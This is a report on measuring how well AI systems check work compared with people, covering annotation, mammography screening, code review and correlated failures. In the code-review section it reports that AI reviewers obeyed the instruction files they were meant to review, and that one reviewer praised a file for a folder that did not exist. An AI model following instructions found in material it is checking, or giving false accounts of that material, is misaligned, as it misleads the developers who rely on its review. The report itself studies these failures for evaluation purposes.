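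This margin grows as people disagree more, whereas Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller margin for less reliable annotators. The two tests measure different things, so their margins aren't directly comparable. Still, an AI could pass one test and fail the other on the same data.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where alpha among the human annotators is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for an AI to preserve.

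### People and models on the same political texts

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared people and models on yes-or-no questions from 14 published political science studies. The questions included whether a campaign message attacked an opponent and whether a speech used emotive language. For each study, 13 models and three human coders labelled the same 100 texts using the same written instructions (a codebook). The models dated from May 2024 to April 2026. The coders were the three researchers themselves, PhD students trained in political science but not in these coding tasks.

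The table gives the average alpha for each pairing, leaving out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse.

| | Seven studies where coders agreed more | Seven studies where coders agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Coder and coder | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Model and coder | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In the second group, matching people is not much of an achievement. For emotive language, the coders' alpha was −0.02 and any two of them agreed on 53% of texts, barely more than coin tosses would produce. Alpha can also be low when coders agree on most texts. In four studies where few texts had the feature in question, the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts but had alphas below 0.45.

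Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which the models agreed least. On this sample, the average alpha with the coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The models were closer to the coders than the crowd workers were in 11 of the 14 studies.

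For two of the studies, five political scientists who specialised in the subject labelled the same 20-text samples. The table shows how often each pairing gave the same label.

| | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and specialist | 93% | 60% |
| Coder and coder | 93% | 60% |
| Specialist and coder | 90% | 56% |
| Specialist and model | 90% | 56% |
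| Coder and model | 96% | 58% |
| Specialist and crowd worker | 68% | 66% |
| Coder and crowd worker | 66% | 51% |
| Model and crowd worker | 68% | 57% |
| Crowd worker and crowd worker | 60% | 66% |
| Model and model | 99% | 57% |

The drop in the last row was inevitable because the researchers chose the texts by how much the models agreed. The drops among specialists and coders are real findings, although they come from few texts.

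Crowd workers agreed with each other on only 60% of the texts that specialists and coders found easy. They were probably careless or misunderstood the instructions, since ambiguity can't explain that much disagreement on easy texts. An AI that beats crowd workers may therefore be no better than a careful coder. Crowd workers may also use AI, which would make the human baseline partly an AI baseline. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and checked for bots to reduce this risk.

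### Ambiguous texts or shared mistakes

The models and the coders had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues left out one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the left-out coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where they didn't. In the other studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. Random slips alone, equally likely on every text, would not have produced these differences.

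Nakamura and colleagues conclude from this that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebook rather than from AI error. They see little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone.

Their best evidence is an experiment with one codebook, for a study of advice given to US presidents during Cold War crises. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then had the coders and models label the same texts again. Alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the coders and several of the models reached 0.54 to 0.64. The coders had written the new rules and seen the texts before, which probably helped them. But the models had neither advantage, and most of the recent ones improved too. Unclear instructions had evidently caused much of the disagreement in that study.

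In the other studies, the disagreement could also come from mistakes that people and models share. Suppose 20 posts are sarcastic and the codebook clearly says to label the intended meaning, but every annotator, human or AI, independently misses the sarcasm 70% of the time. Any two annotators then agree on 58% of the posts (0.7² + 0.3²). They would also agree on 58% if the posts were truly ambiguous and 70% of annotators favoured one reading. But when annotators miss the sarcasm this often, the majority of three is wrong on 78% of the posts.

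When human annotators sometimes miss sarcasm, an AI that always recognised it would match their labels less often than one that missed it as often as they do. The more accurate AI would therefore do worse on both the Alternative Annotator Test and its successor. Annotators can also all be wrong about a text without this showing in their agreement, since reversing every label on the text leaves the agreement unchanged.

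The specialists also disagreed about the contested texts, which makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation. However, there were only five specialists, and they can make the same mistakes as everyone else.

The human baseline may also have been too low. The coders had no training, no trial round and no discussion of difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They chose these conditions so that the coders and the models had the same information, but a team that normally trains its coders would be giving up a better check than these coders provided.

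Nakamura and colleagues partly address this concern with three more datasets that have detailed codebooks and labels by the original coders. In a study of nostalgia in party politics, the original coders' alpha with each other was 0.56, and two models' alphas with those coders were 0.54 and 0.57. In a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, two models reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while Nakamura and colleagues reached only 0.46. The models might have seen some of these labels in training, a risk that Calderon and colleagues raise about public datasets.

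Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. This finds contested texts with little effort, but it will miss any on which all the models make the same mistake. People should therefore also label a random sample, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend doing first.

Some texts will remain ambiguous, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly mention taxes and another 100 could go either way, the share is between 30% and 40%. The range is too narrow if reviewers overlook ambiguous texts.

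### Separating the task's errors from the model's

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to calculate how much of a model's error comes from the task. They used four educational datasets with ordered categories, such as ratings of how grammatical a sentence is. Labels from earlier annotators served as the reference standard. Two graduate students who had not produced those labels then annotated 40 items per task, following the same instructions as the models.

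Xu and colleagues separate errors that are one category off from larger ones, and divide each group between the task and the model. If people make a certain type of error on a share *h* of items and the model on a share *m*, the part they attribute to the task is

*m* × *h* / (*h* + *m*)

and the rest is the model's own. If people are wrong on 20% of items and the model on 30%, the task accounts for 12 percentage points and the model for 18.

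GPT-5 made fewer errors than the much older GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all of the improvement was in the model's own errors, while the error attributed to the task changed by less than 1%. The error attributed to the task also changed little across prompts. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their method.

However, the formula would produce much of this pattern anyway. Suppose that people's error rate is 5% and that a new model has an error rate of 20%, down from 30% for the old one. The part attributed to the task falls only from 4.3 to 4.0 percentage points, regardless of which kinds of mistakes the new model avoids. The formula also uses only overall error rates, so it doesn't account for whether people and the model were wrong on the same items. Even if a model made the same mistakes as people on the same items, the formula would attribute half of them to the model.

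Like Nakamura and colleagues, Xu and colleagues attribute difficulties that people and models share to the task. They assume that the reference labels are right and that careful annotators' errors reflect ambiguity. If the students misunderstood a clear instruction in the same way as the model, the method would wrongly treat part of the model's error as unavoidable.

The results can still help decide what to fix. On one task, rating how far a teacher builds on a student's remark, most of the students' errors were one category off, and using 200 more labelled examples to improve the prompt raised the model's accuracy substantially. On another, classifying a tutor's teaching moves, most errors were larger and better prompts helped little. This pattern is worth investigating, but four tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

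### Repeated approval under a shared bias

When nobody can look up the right label, repeated approval can be worthless because annotators may share a bias, as Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) explain in *JABER*. Human and AI annotators may, for example, all tend to prefer the longer of two answers even when it is worse. Organisations may still ask for more opinions, especially with AI self-checking, because having a model review the same label ten times costs little.

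Suppose that 60% of labels are right, and that a checker approves 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If the checks are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that a label is right by four, so after three approvals the probability is about 99%. But if a shared bias leads checkers to approve 80% of wrong labels too, approvals can't distinguish those labels from right ones that the bias doesn't affect. Yang and colleagues prove that if bias makes checkers approve a wrong label more than half the time, a method that assumes independence will assign an ever higher probability that the label is right as checks are added.

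The quality-control method JABER accounts for the possibility that annotators approve a wrong label because they share a bias. In an example with a 30% chance of such a bias, three approvals raise the probability that the label is correct to only about 86% under JABER's model. The method then compares the costs of accepting the label, checking it again, asking for a new label or sending it to an arbitrator. A new label helps only if the bias affects labelling differently from checking. The best arbitrator has evidence the other checkers lacked.

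In a dataset of AI judgements designed to be difficult, Yang and colleagues found that follow-up judgements supported the first choice in 68.8% of cases where it was right and 68.5% where it was wrong, so approval was almost no evidence that the first choice was correct. In another dataset, follow-up judgements helped identify wrong labels, but the replacement labels were wrong more often than the originals.

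They also tested JABER on 40 factual claims, with a misleading background account to create a shared bias. One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. It was published that day, so the first label, "refuted", was right. The background account gave the date as 22 September, and two AI models that received it supported the claim. JABER's estimated probability that the new, wrong label was correct reached 76%, but JABER still sent the claim to a third model, which looked up the evidence without the misleading account and restored the right label.

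JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, and a version that ignored shared bias made one, which could easily be chance. A fixed sequence of checks, planned with the same model of bias, did exactly as well as JABER. JABER cost only 2.7% less than a simpler way of tracking bias, and it cost 19% more when the penalties for errors and unresolved claims were lower. These results support accounting for shared bias more strongly than they support using JABER to do it.

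JABER also needs an estimate of how strong the bias is, which agreement can't provide. Yang and colleagues estimated it from 16 claims with known answers. An organisation whose labels have no reference standard should also find some items whose correct labels don't depend on annotators' opinions. A company that sorts complaints could ask some customers what they meant, and a research team could commission texts written to fit a given label. Commissioned texts may be easier to label than real ones, just as planted bugs are often easier to find, but they can reveal mistakes that people and the AI share.

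## Comparing kinds of error as well as error rates

Two checkers with the same miss rate can do very different amounts of harm if one of them misses worse faults. To compare them, an evaluator can sort errors into types, give each type a cost, and add up:

expected harm = sum over all types of (number of errors × miss rate × cost of one missed error)

Suppose a test contains 90 minor defects and 10 severe ones, and two checkers each miss 20 of the 100. The first misses only minor defects, while the second misses 18 minor and 2 severe. Each missed minor defect does 1 unit of harm, and each missed severe one does 50.

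| | Harm from minor defects | Harm from severe defects | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker | 90 × 22.2% × 1 = 20 | 10 × 0% × 50 = 0 | 20 |
| Second checker | 90 × 20% × 1 = 18 | 10 × 20% × 50 = 100 | 118 |

The number of errors of each type depends on the author, the miss rates depend mainly on the checker, and the harm from missed errors depends on where the work will be used. An organisation that switches from human authors to a coding agent should therefore count the errors of each type again. The agent might make fewer typing mistakes but just as many security errors, so a checker that suited the human authors' mix of errors might no longer be suitable.

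### Small and large cancers

In breast screening, the size of a missed tumour roughly indicates how serious the miss was. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) searched 1,829 mammography examinations from six European centres for cancers on which a commercial AI and human readers had disagreed. They found 26, of which the AI had missed 15 and the human readers 11. Fourteen radiologists then described each cancer without knowing whether the AI or the human readers had missed it.

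The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed (p = 0.0014). Most of the other differences were not statistically significant. The table shows how often the radiologists gave each description.

| Description | Cancers the AI missed | Cancers people missed | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible lesion | 29% | 16% | Yes |
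| Mass | 40% | 42% | No |
| Calcifications (calcium deposits) | 18% | 27% | No |
| Very visible lesion | 17% | 26% | No |
| Very likely to be cancer | 20% | 32% | No |

The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that the cancers the AI missed were "less often calcified". The p-values for these descriptions are also hard to interpret because they come from McNemar's test, which is meant for two sets of results on the same items. Here the test was applied to two different groups of cancers.

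People missed fewer cancers than the AI (11 against 15), but their misses did more harm in total if each was, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as one of the AI's (15/11). That is plausible for tumours more than twice as wide. Neither count is a proper miss rate, though, because the study counted a cancer as missed by people if even one of several readers overlooked it, and it left out cancers that the AI and all the readers missed.

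The size difference needs confirmation. The data did not include the cancers' locations, so one radiologist measured every tumour at the spot where most of the 14 readers had marked something. Ten of the 11 cancers that people missed came from one centre in Padua. The analysis also seems to have pooled two views of each breast, which would count most tumours twice and make the p-value too small for a sample of 26 cancers.

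Larger studies also suggest that AI tends to miss smaller tumours. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a Norwegian study in which the 212 cancers an AI missed were generally smaller than the 745 it found. But the cancers AI misses can still be harmful. In a Swedish study from the same review, an AI missed seven cancers, all invasive. Three were low-grade tumours of at most 7 mm, but another three measured 20 mm.

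### The right breast but the wrong place

A checker can also flag a faulty item without finding the fault. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) scored an AI in two ways on mammograms from 600 women. The UK screening programme had used the same mammograms to test its own readers. The coarse method counted the AI as right if it flagged a breast that contained cancer, while the stricter method also required it to mark where the cancer was.

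The two methods gave different results for five breasts. The AI had flagged all five, so the coarse method counted them as correct. But these breasts contained eight cancers. The AI had failed to locate four of them and had given another a score too low for a recall.

In one of the breasts, which had an 8 mm tumour, the AI gave its highest score to a different spot. The woman would have been called back for tests, but a doctor who trusted the AI's score could have examined the wrong area. In another breast, the AI found only two of the three tumours. Taib and colleagues warn that this could have led a surgeon to remove too little tissue.

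The coarse method flattered people even more than it flattered the AI.

| | Breasts with cancer flagged | Cancers located and flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Average human reader | 87.5% | 83.2% |

However, the stricter method may have favoured the AI. In breasts with cancer, the researchers ignored any marks outside the tumour, so a reader who marked more places had more chances to hit it and was not penalised for the misses. The AI had made five marks in the breast with the 8 mm tumour. Lunit, which makes the AI, funded the study, though Taib and colleagues state that the company had no part in producing it.

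Published studies rarely report location errors. Only one of the seven studies in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* did. According to the review, these errors can harm patients and reduce radiologists' confidence in the AI.

The same problem is much larger in code review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Meta of a tool that points reviewers to the riskiest parts of a change. The test used 208 AI-written changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. The tool flagged 58% of the changes as needing a comment, but one of its top five findings was in the right place for only 10%. An evaluator could therefore report a miss rate of 42% or 90% for the same tool. The 90% figure may be too high, because some of the findings counted as misplaced could be real problems that the human reviewers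 overlooked.

### What people and AI comment on

Coding agents take standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md, which tell them what commands to run and what conventions to follow. One wrong line can affect everything an agent does in a project, and ordinary software tests don't check whether the instructions are true or sensible. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed these files to find out how people and AI review them.

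Only 792 of the pull requests (28%) received a comment that raised a real concern about the instructions. In another 949, reviewers discussed other parts of the change but not the instruction file. People and AI focused on different things when they commented on the instructions.

| Subject | Share of people's comments | Share of AI's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A wrong statement about the project | 7.8% | 2.5% |
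| Security | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| A conflict with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

Yang and colleagues then had three AI tools review 446 of the pull requests, with access to the whole project. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these pull requests. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, raised 3.9% of these concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. The benchmark contains only concerns that people raised, so it doesn't measure what AI finds and people miss.

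It is also unclear what a good score would be without a second group of human reviewers for comparison, because two people reviewing the same file might raise mostly different concerns too.

The missed concerns seem to have mattered. The changes' authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that AI caught. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers treated an author's action as one sign that a concern was valid. Some reviews were also misleading. One AI reviewer praised an instruction file for its correct folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

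Another problem is that the AI reviewers loaded this kind of file as instructions to themselves and, in several cases, obeyed the rules they were supposed to be checking.

We can't apply the low scores to ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one test in which single tools found 20–32% of the problems in code, and another in which the best tool scored 73–77%.

### Counting what only the AI found

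For ordinary code, some researchers have examined the AI comments that match nothing a person said. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) started with 447 improvements that people had suggested in 179 pull requests. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, suggested the same improvement in 45 cases (10%), or 103 (23%) counting partial matches.

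The model also made 1,189 comments that matched no human comment. The researchers read 292 of these and felt able to judge 269. They found 115 (43%) meaningful, 68 (25%) not meaningful, and the rest too general to be much use. One of the meaningful comments caught a bug that the human reviewers had missed. The code was supposed to shorten two long lists of domain names, but it overwrote the first list with the second.

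If the sample was typical, the AI raised about 470 meaningful points that people had not, slightly more than the 447 that people raised. However, the researchers, not the projects' developers, judged which points were meaningful, and a meaningful point can still be minor.

Another way to judge suggestions is by whether developers adopt them. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people but only 16.6% of those from AI. Because AI made over three times as many suggestions, developers adopted almost the same number from each.

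| | Suggestions | Adopted (approximate) | Not adopted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25,673 | 14,500 | 11,200 |
| AI | 88,011 | 14,600 | 73,400 |

In these projects, developers adopted about as many suggestions from AI as from people, but AI made more than six times as many suggestions that went unused as people did. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions, 29% were incorrect and 16% were unnecessary, but in 24% of cases the developer fixed the problem another way.

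AI and human reviewers also did different jobs. More than 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. In 31% of their comments on human-written code, human reviewers asked questions to understand the change, such as why the author had removed something. An organisation that drops human review also loses those questions.

Comparisons of this kind can mislead when the human and AI samples are selected differently. Maddila and colleagues report that 19.1% of human comments at Meta were about security and 44.4% about correctness, compared with 2.0% and 25.5% of AI comments. But every human comment in the sample had led to a code change, while the AI sample included comments that developers had ignored. Among AI comments that developers had acted on, 20.1% were about security and 46.1% about correctness, almost the same as for people. The first comparison suggests that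 AI makes many low-value comments, but not that it misses more security flaws than people do.

The share of a reviewer's comments that are about one kind of error can't show how often the reviewer misses that kind. If a person leaves 10 comments on a program and 2 are about security, the share is 20%. An AI that leaves 100 comments, with only the same 2 about security, has a share of 2% but has missed no security problem that the person caught.

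Kinds of error are much easier to compare in a test with known faults of known severity. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a known bug into a real project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones when it revised its own reviews. Two smaller open-weight models showed no clear difference by severity. A single miss rate would understate how well GPT-5.2 does on high-severity bugs, although it still missed more than half of them.

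### Choosing categories before seeing the results

An evaluator who sorts errors after seeing the results can favour one checker, even unintentionally. If the AI missed five errors in file read permissions, an evaluator who wants to adopt it could decide that these were "configuration problems" and therefore minor. The evaluator should write down the categories and the rule for assigning errors to them before anyone runs the test.

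The categories should reflect what happens if an error gets through, including who would be affected, how soon someone would notice, and whether the damage could be undone. Three or four levels of severity are usually enough, since adding more leaves fewer errors in each level for estimating a miss rate. The categories should also include failures that a miss rate does not capture, such as flagging the wrong place, proposing a harmful fix, or returning no result at all.

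Yang and colleagues' method is a good model. Two of them read about 300 pull requests to develop a list of concerns and settled the definitions before coding the rest. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each comment. A test of checkers could likewise have graders rate each fault's severity without knowing which checker missed it.

Two people should grade the faults separately, because frequent disagreement about severity means the definitions need work. In *CR-Bench-v2*, an AI model assigned the severity labels, and Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that any labelling mistakes carry over into the results. An organisation that uses AI for this step should have people confirm at least the severe faults.

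The test also needs enough severe defects. In the example at the start of this section, the first checker missed none of 10 severe defects and the second missed 2. That difference accounts for nearly all the difference in harm, but it could easily be due to chance. A checker that misses none of 10 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence). If it misses none of 100, that limit falls to about 3%.

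Severe faults are rare in real work, so the evaluator should include a larger share of them in the test than occurs naturally. This doesn't distort the estimate of harm as long as the miss rates come from the test and the error counts come from real work. The evaluator should still add them slowly, as with other planted faults.

### Setting costs when people disagree

*CR-Bench-v2* labels bugs as low, medium or high severity but doesn't specify how much worse a high-severity bug is. Turning such labels into harm scores of 1, 2 and 3 would be a mistake. If a severe defect in the opening example were scored 3 instead of 50, the second checker's total harm would be 24, barely more than the first checker's 20.

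People in an organisation often disagree about the right figure. A security team might say that a severe defect is 50 times as bad as a minor one, while a product manager says 20. They may not have to settle it. Suppose checker A misses 10% of minor defects and 30% of severe ones, and checker B misses 30% of minor defects and 10% of severe ones. With 90 minor and 10 severe defects, A misses 12 and B misses 28. If a severe defect costs *c* times as much as a minor one, the harm is

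A: 9 + 3*c*

B: 27 + *c*

These are equal when *c* is 9. The security team's and the product manager's figures are both above 9, so both should choose B, even though it misses more than twice as many defects. If a third person said 5, the disagreement would affect the choice.

In that case, the organisation could look at the lost working time, refunds and lost customers that resulted from past incidents. It could also use A for work where a severe defect is unlikely and B for the rest. Averaging everyone's figures is a poor solution because it rewards whoever exaggerates most.

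The people who would suffer the harm should help decide how much weight each kind of error gets. A company that saves money by dropping a human check has a reason to give leaked customer data too little weight, and a hospital could underrate the worry that an unnecessary recall causes. For harms that no saving could justify, the organisation should cap the number of misses instead of weighting them, so that good results on minor faults can't make up for them.

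### What false alarms cost

The formula so far covers only misses. To include false alarms, the evaluator adds the number of false alarms multiplied by the cost of dealing with each one, which depends on what happens after the alarm. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* combined results at different thresholds for Transpara, the program used in the MASAI trial. Per 100,000 examinations, the results work out as follows.

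| Threshold | False alarms | Missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71,830 | 20 |
| 9 | 10,770 | 120 |

The lower threshold catches 100 more cancers and raises about 61,000 more false alarms, or roughly 610 for each extra cancer. The comparison is approximate because different studies contributed to each row. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only means that a radiologist reads the image, but clearly not if it means calling the woman back for tests.

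The checker that catches the most faults can also raise the most false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which several AI models reviewed scientific software containing planted defects. The models caught between 31 and 46 of 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects and wrongly rejected the most sound changes.

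Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. A checker with GPT-5.6 Sol's results would catch about 49 of the faulty changes and reject about 551 sound ones. A checker that caught faults at the lowest rate in the test, but raised no false alarms, would catch 33. The first checker would catch 16 more faults but raise about 34 false alarms for each extra one. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to deal with, each extra fault caught requires nearly nine hours of work. That effort is worthwhile for a flaw that exposes payment details but excessive for a misaligned button.

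In the astrophysics system, another AI agent handles the rejections, so a false alarm mainly uses computing time and one of the agent's five attempts. When people handle them, false alarms also take up their attention and reduce their trust. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a review of research on programs that scan code for security flaws, found that over two-thirds of the papers identified false alarms as a recurring problem for developers. It describes developers spending hours on a warning that turns out to be wrong, then trusting the tool less.

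Lost trust can cancel out a low miss rate. If a checker misses a share *m* of faults and developers act on a share *a* of its correct warnings, the share of faults that remain is

1 − *a*(1 − *m*)

Suppose one checker misses 5% of faults but raises so many false alarms that developers act on only half of its correct warnings. About 53% of the faults remain. A second checker misses 30%, but its warnings are usually right and developers act on 90% of the correct ones, so 37% of the faults remain. These values of *a* (50% and 90%) are invented, and research on scanning tools measures complaints better than ignored warnings. An organisation can estimate its own value by following up a sample of correct warnings, and should repeat this after a few months in case developers have begun to ignore them.

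An evaluator needs to know what share of known bugs an AI reviewer finds, as well as the vendor's figure for "useful" comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, both revising their own reviews, each found about a third of the bugs, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

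The comparison should also include people's false alarms. In Taib and colleagues' test, the average human reader wrongly flagged 184 of 882 breasts without cancer, while the AI wrongly flagged 111 at its recommended threshold. When the researchers lowered the AI's threshold to match people's false-alarm rate, it located and flagged 298 of the 328 cancers, while people found 273. Matching false-alarm rates prevents a checker from looking better just because it flags more.

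Sending warnings to the programmer first can also reduce the time spent on false alarms. Newman and colleagues recommend that programmers get an AI review and revise their code before asking a colleague to review it. The programmer knows the code and can often dismiss a false alarm quickly, whereas a reviewer would have to investigate it. But a programmer who believes the code is correct may also dismiss a true warning, so someone else should check a sample of the dismissals, starting with the most severe categories.

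## Measuring whether author and checker fail on the same items

A checker's miss rate also depends on who made the errors. The share of all work that goes out with an undetected error is

author's error rate × conditional miss rate

where the conditional miss rate is the checker's miss rate on the errors that this author actually makes. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 changes, 60 of them faulty, and a second copy of the same model checks them. In a test with faults written by people, the copy missed 20%, so the team expects 12 faulty changes to get through. If the copy misses 50% of the agent's own faults, 30 get through.

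A team choosing a checker for one particular author can ignore the author's error rate, because it is the same whoever does the checking. The rate matters when the team compares whole processes, because a process with a worse checker can still let fewer errors through. If an AI gets 4% of changes wrong and a second copy of it misses half of those errors, 2% of changes go out faulty. If people get 8% wrong and their colleagues miss 30% of those errors, 2.4% go out faulty.

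### The joint failure formula

Let *p* be the share of tasks on which the author makes an error, and *q* the share on which the checker would overlook one. An evaluator could estimate *q* by planting errors in a random sample of tasks. If the author's errors have nothing to do with the checker's blind spots, errors get through on a share *pq* of tasks. In general, the share is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

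where *r* is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. It is 0 when they are unrelated and positive when they tend to fall on the same tasks. Dividing the result by *p* gives the conditional miss rate. The table shows the results when *p* and *q* are both 10%.

| Correlation (*r*) | Tasks on which an error gets through | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
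| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

If the correlation is 0.4, a team that relied on the 10% miss rate from planted errors would expect 1% of tasks to go out with errors, but the true figure would be 4.6%.

The correlation is easy to misread when *p* and *q* differ. If the author errs on 5% of tasks and the checker has blind spots on 20%, *r* can't exceed about 0.46. That looks moderate, but at that value the checker misses every error the author makes. Evaluators should therefore publish the conditional miss rate instead.

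### Why hard tasks cause shared failures

An author and a checker can fail on the same items even if they have nothing in common. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) mathematically modeled shared failures in programs that different people write separately for the same job. The model's key idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that the demands on a program vary in difficulty.

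Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy, and an author and a checker each have a 2% chance of failing on them. The other 10% are hard, and each has a 50% chance of failing. On any given task, one's failure has no effect on the other's. Each fails on 6.8% of tasks overall, so if their failures were unrelated across all tasks, they would fail together on 0.46%. In fact they fail together on

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 2.5%

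of tasks, about 5.5 times as many. The conditional miss rate is 37%, compared with the checker's overall rate of 6.8%, because most of the author's errors are on the hard tasks.

In this model, the rate at which author and checker both fail equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across tasks. It is therefore higher than it would be if their failures were independent whenever some tasks are harder than others.

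The calculation assumes that the same tasks are hard for both. Suppose instead that 10% of tasks are hard only for the author, another 10% are hard only for the checker, and the remaining 80% are easy for both. They then fail together on only 0.23% of tasks, half the rate expected if their failures were independent. A human reviewer of AI work might come closer to this case than a copy of the AI would. But if the AI's errors are mostly on tasks that are hard for everyone, the reviewer will miss many of them too. A high conditional miss rate in AI self-checking therefore doesn't by itself show that a person would do better.

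### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of whether separate authors fail independently studied human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and adopts the majority's output. Its promised very high reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

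Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

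Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were far more dependent than others. One of the Californian programs failed on only 936 of the million inputs, but these included all 323 on which one of the Virginian programs failed. If used to check that program, it would have produced a wrong result whenever that program failed. Another Californian program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any Virginian program.

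Several students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

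### What the experiment showed

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result for years. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students argued that the experiment measured a casual process with "classroom programmers", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

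In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so the number of identical faults is a poor measure of shared failures. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities had tested for it and reached the same conclusion as their own experiment.

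They also complained that critics had exaggerated their claim, which was only that independence did not hold for this one problem. They had never said that N-version programming was useless, and their own data suggest that it helps. Single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%. That is a large improvement, although independent failures would have brought the figure down to about 0.0001%. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, likewise describes clear evidence that using different versions makes a system more reliable, but no agreement on how much.

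For AI self-checking, this means that a second check may still catch errors even when the author's and checker's failures are correlated, so its benefit should be measured. The measurement should count the errors that get past both author and checker, whether or not the two seem to have made the same mistake.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents running 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, which made 69 attempts, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, there were 429 shared failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

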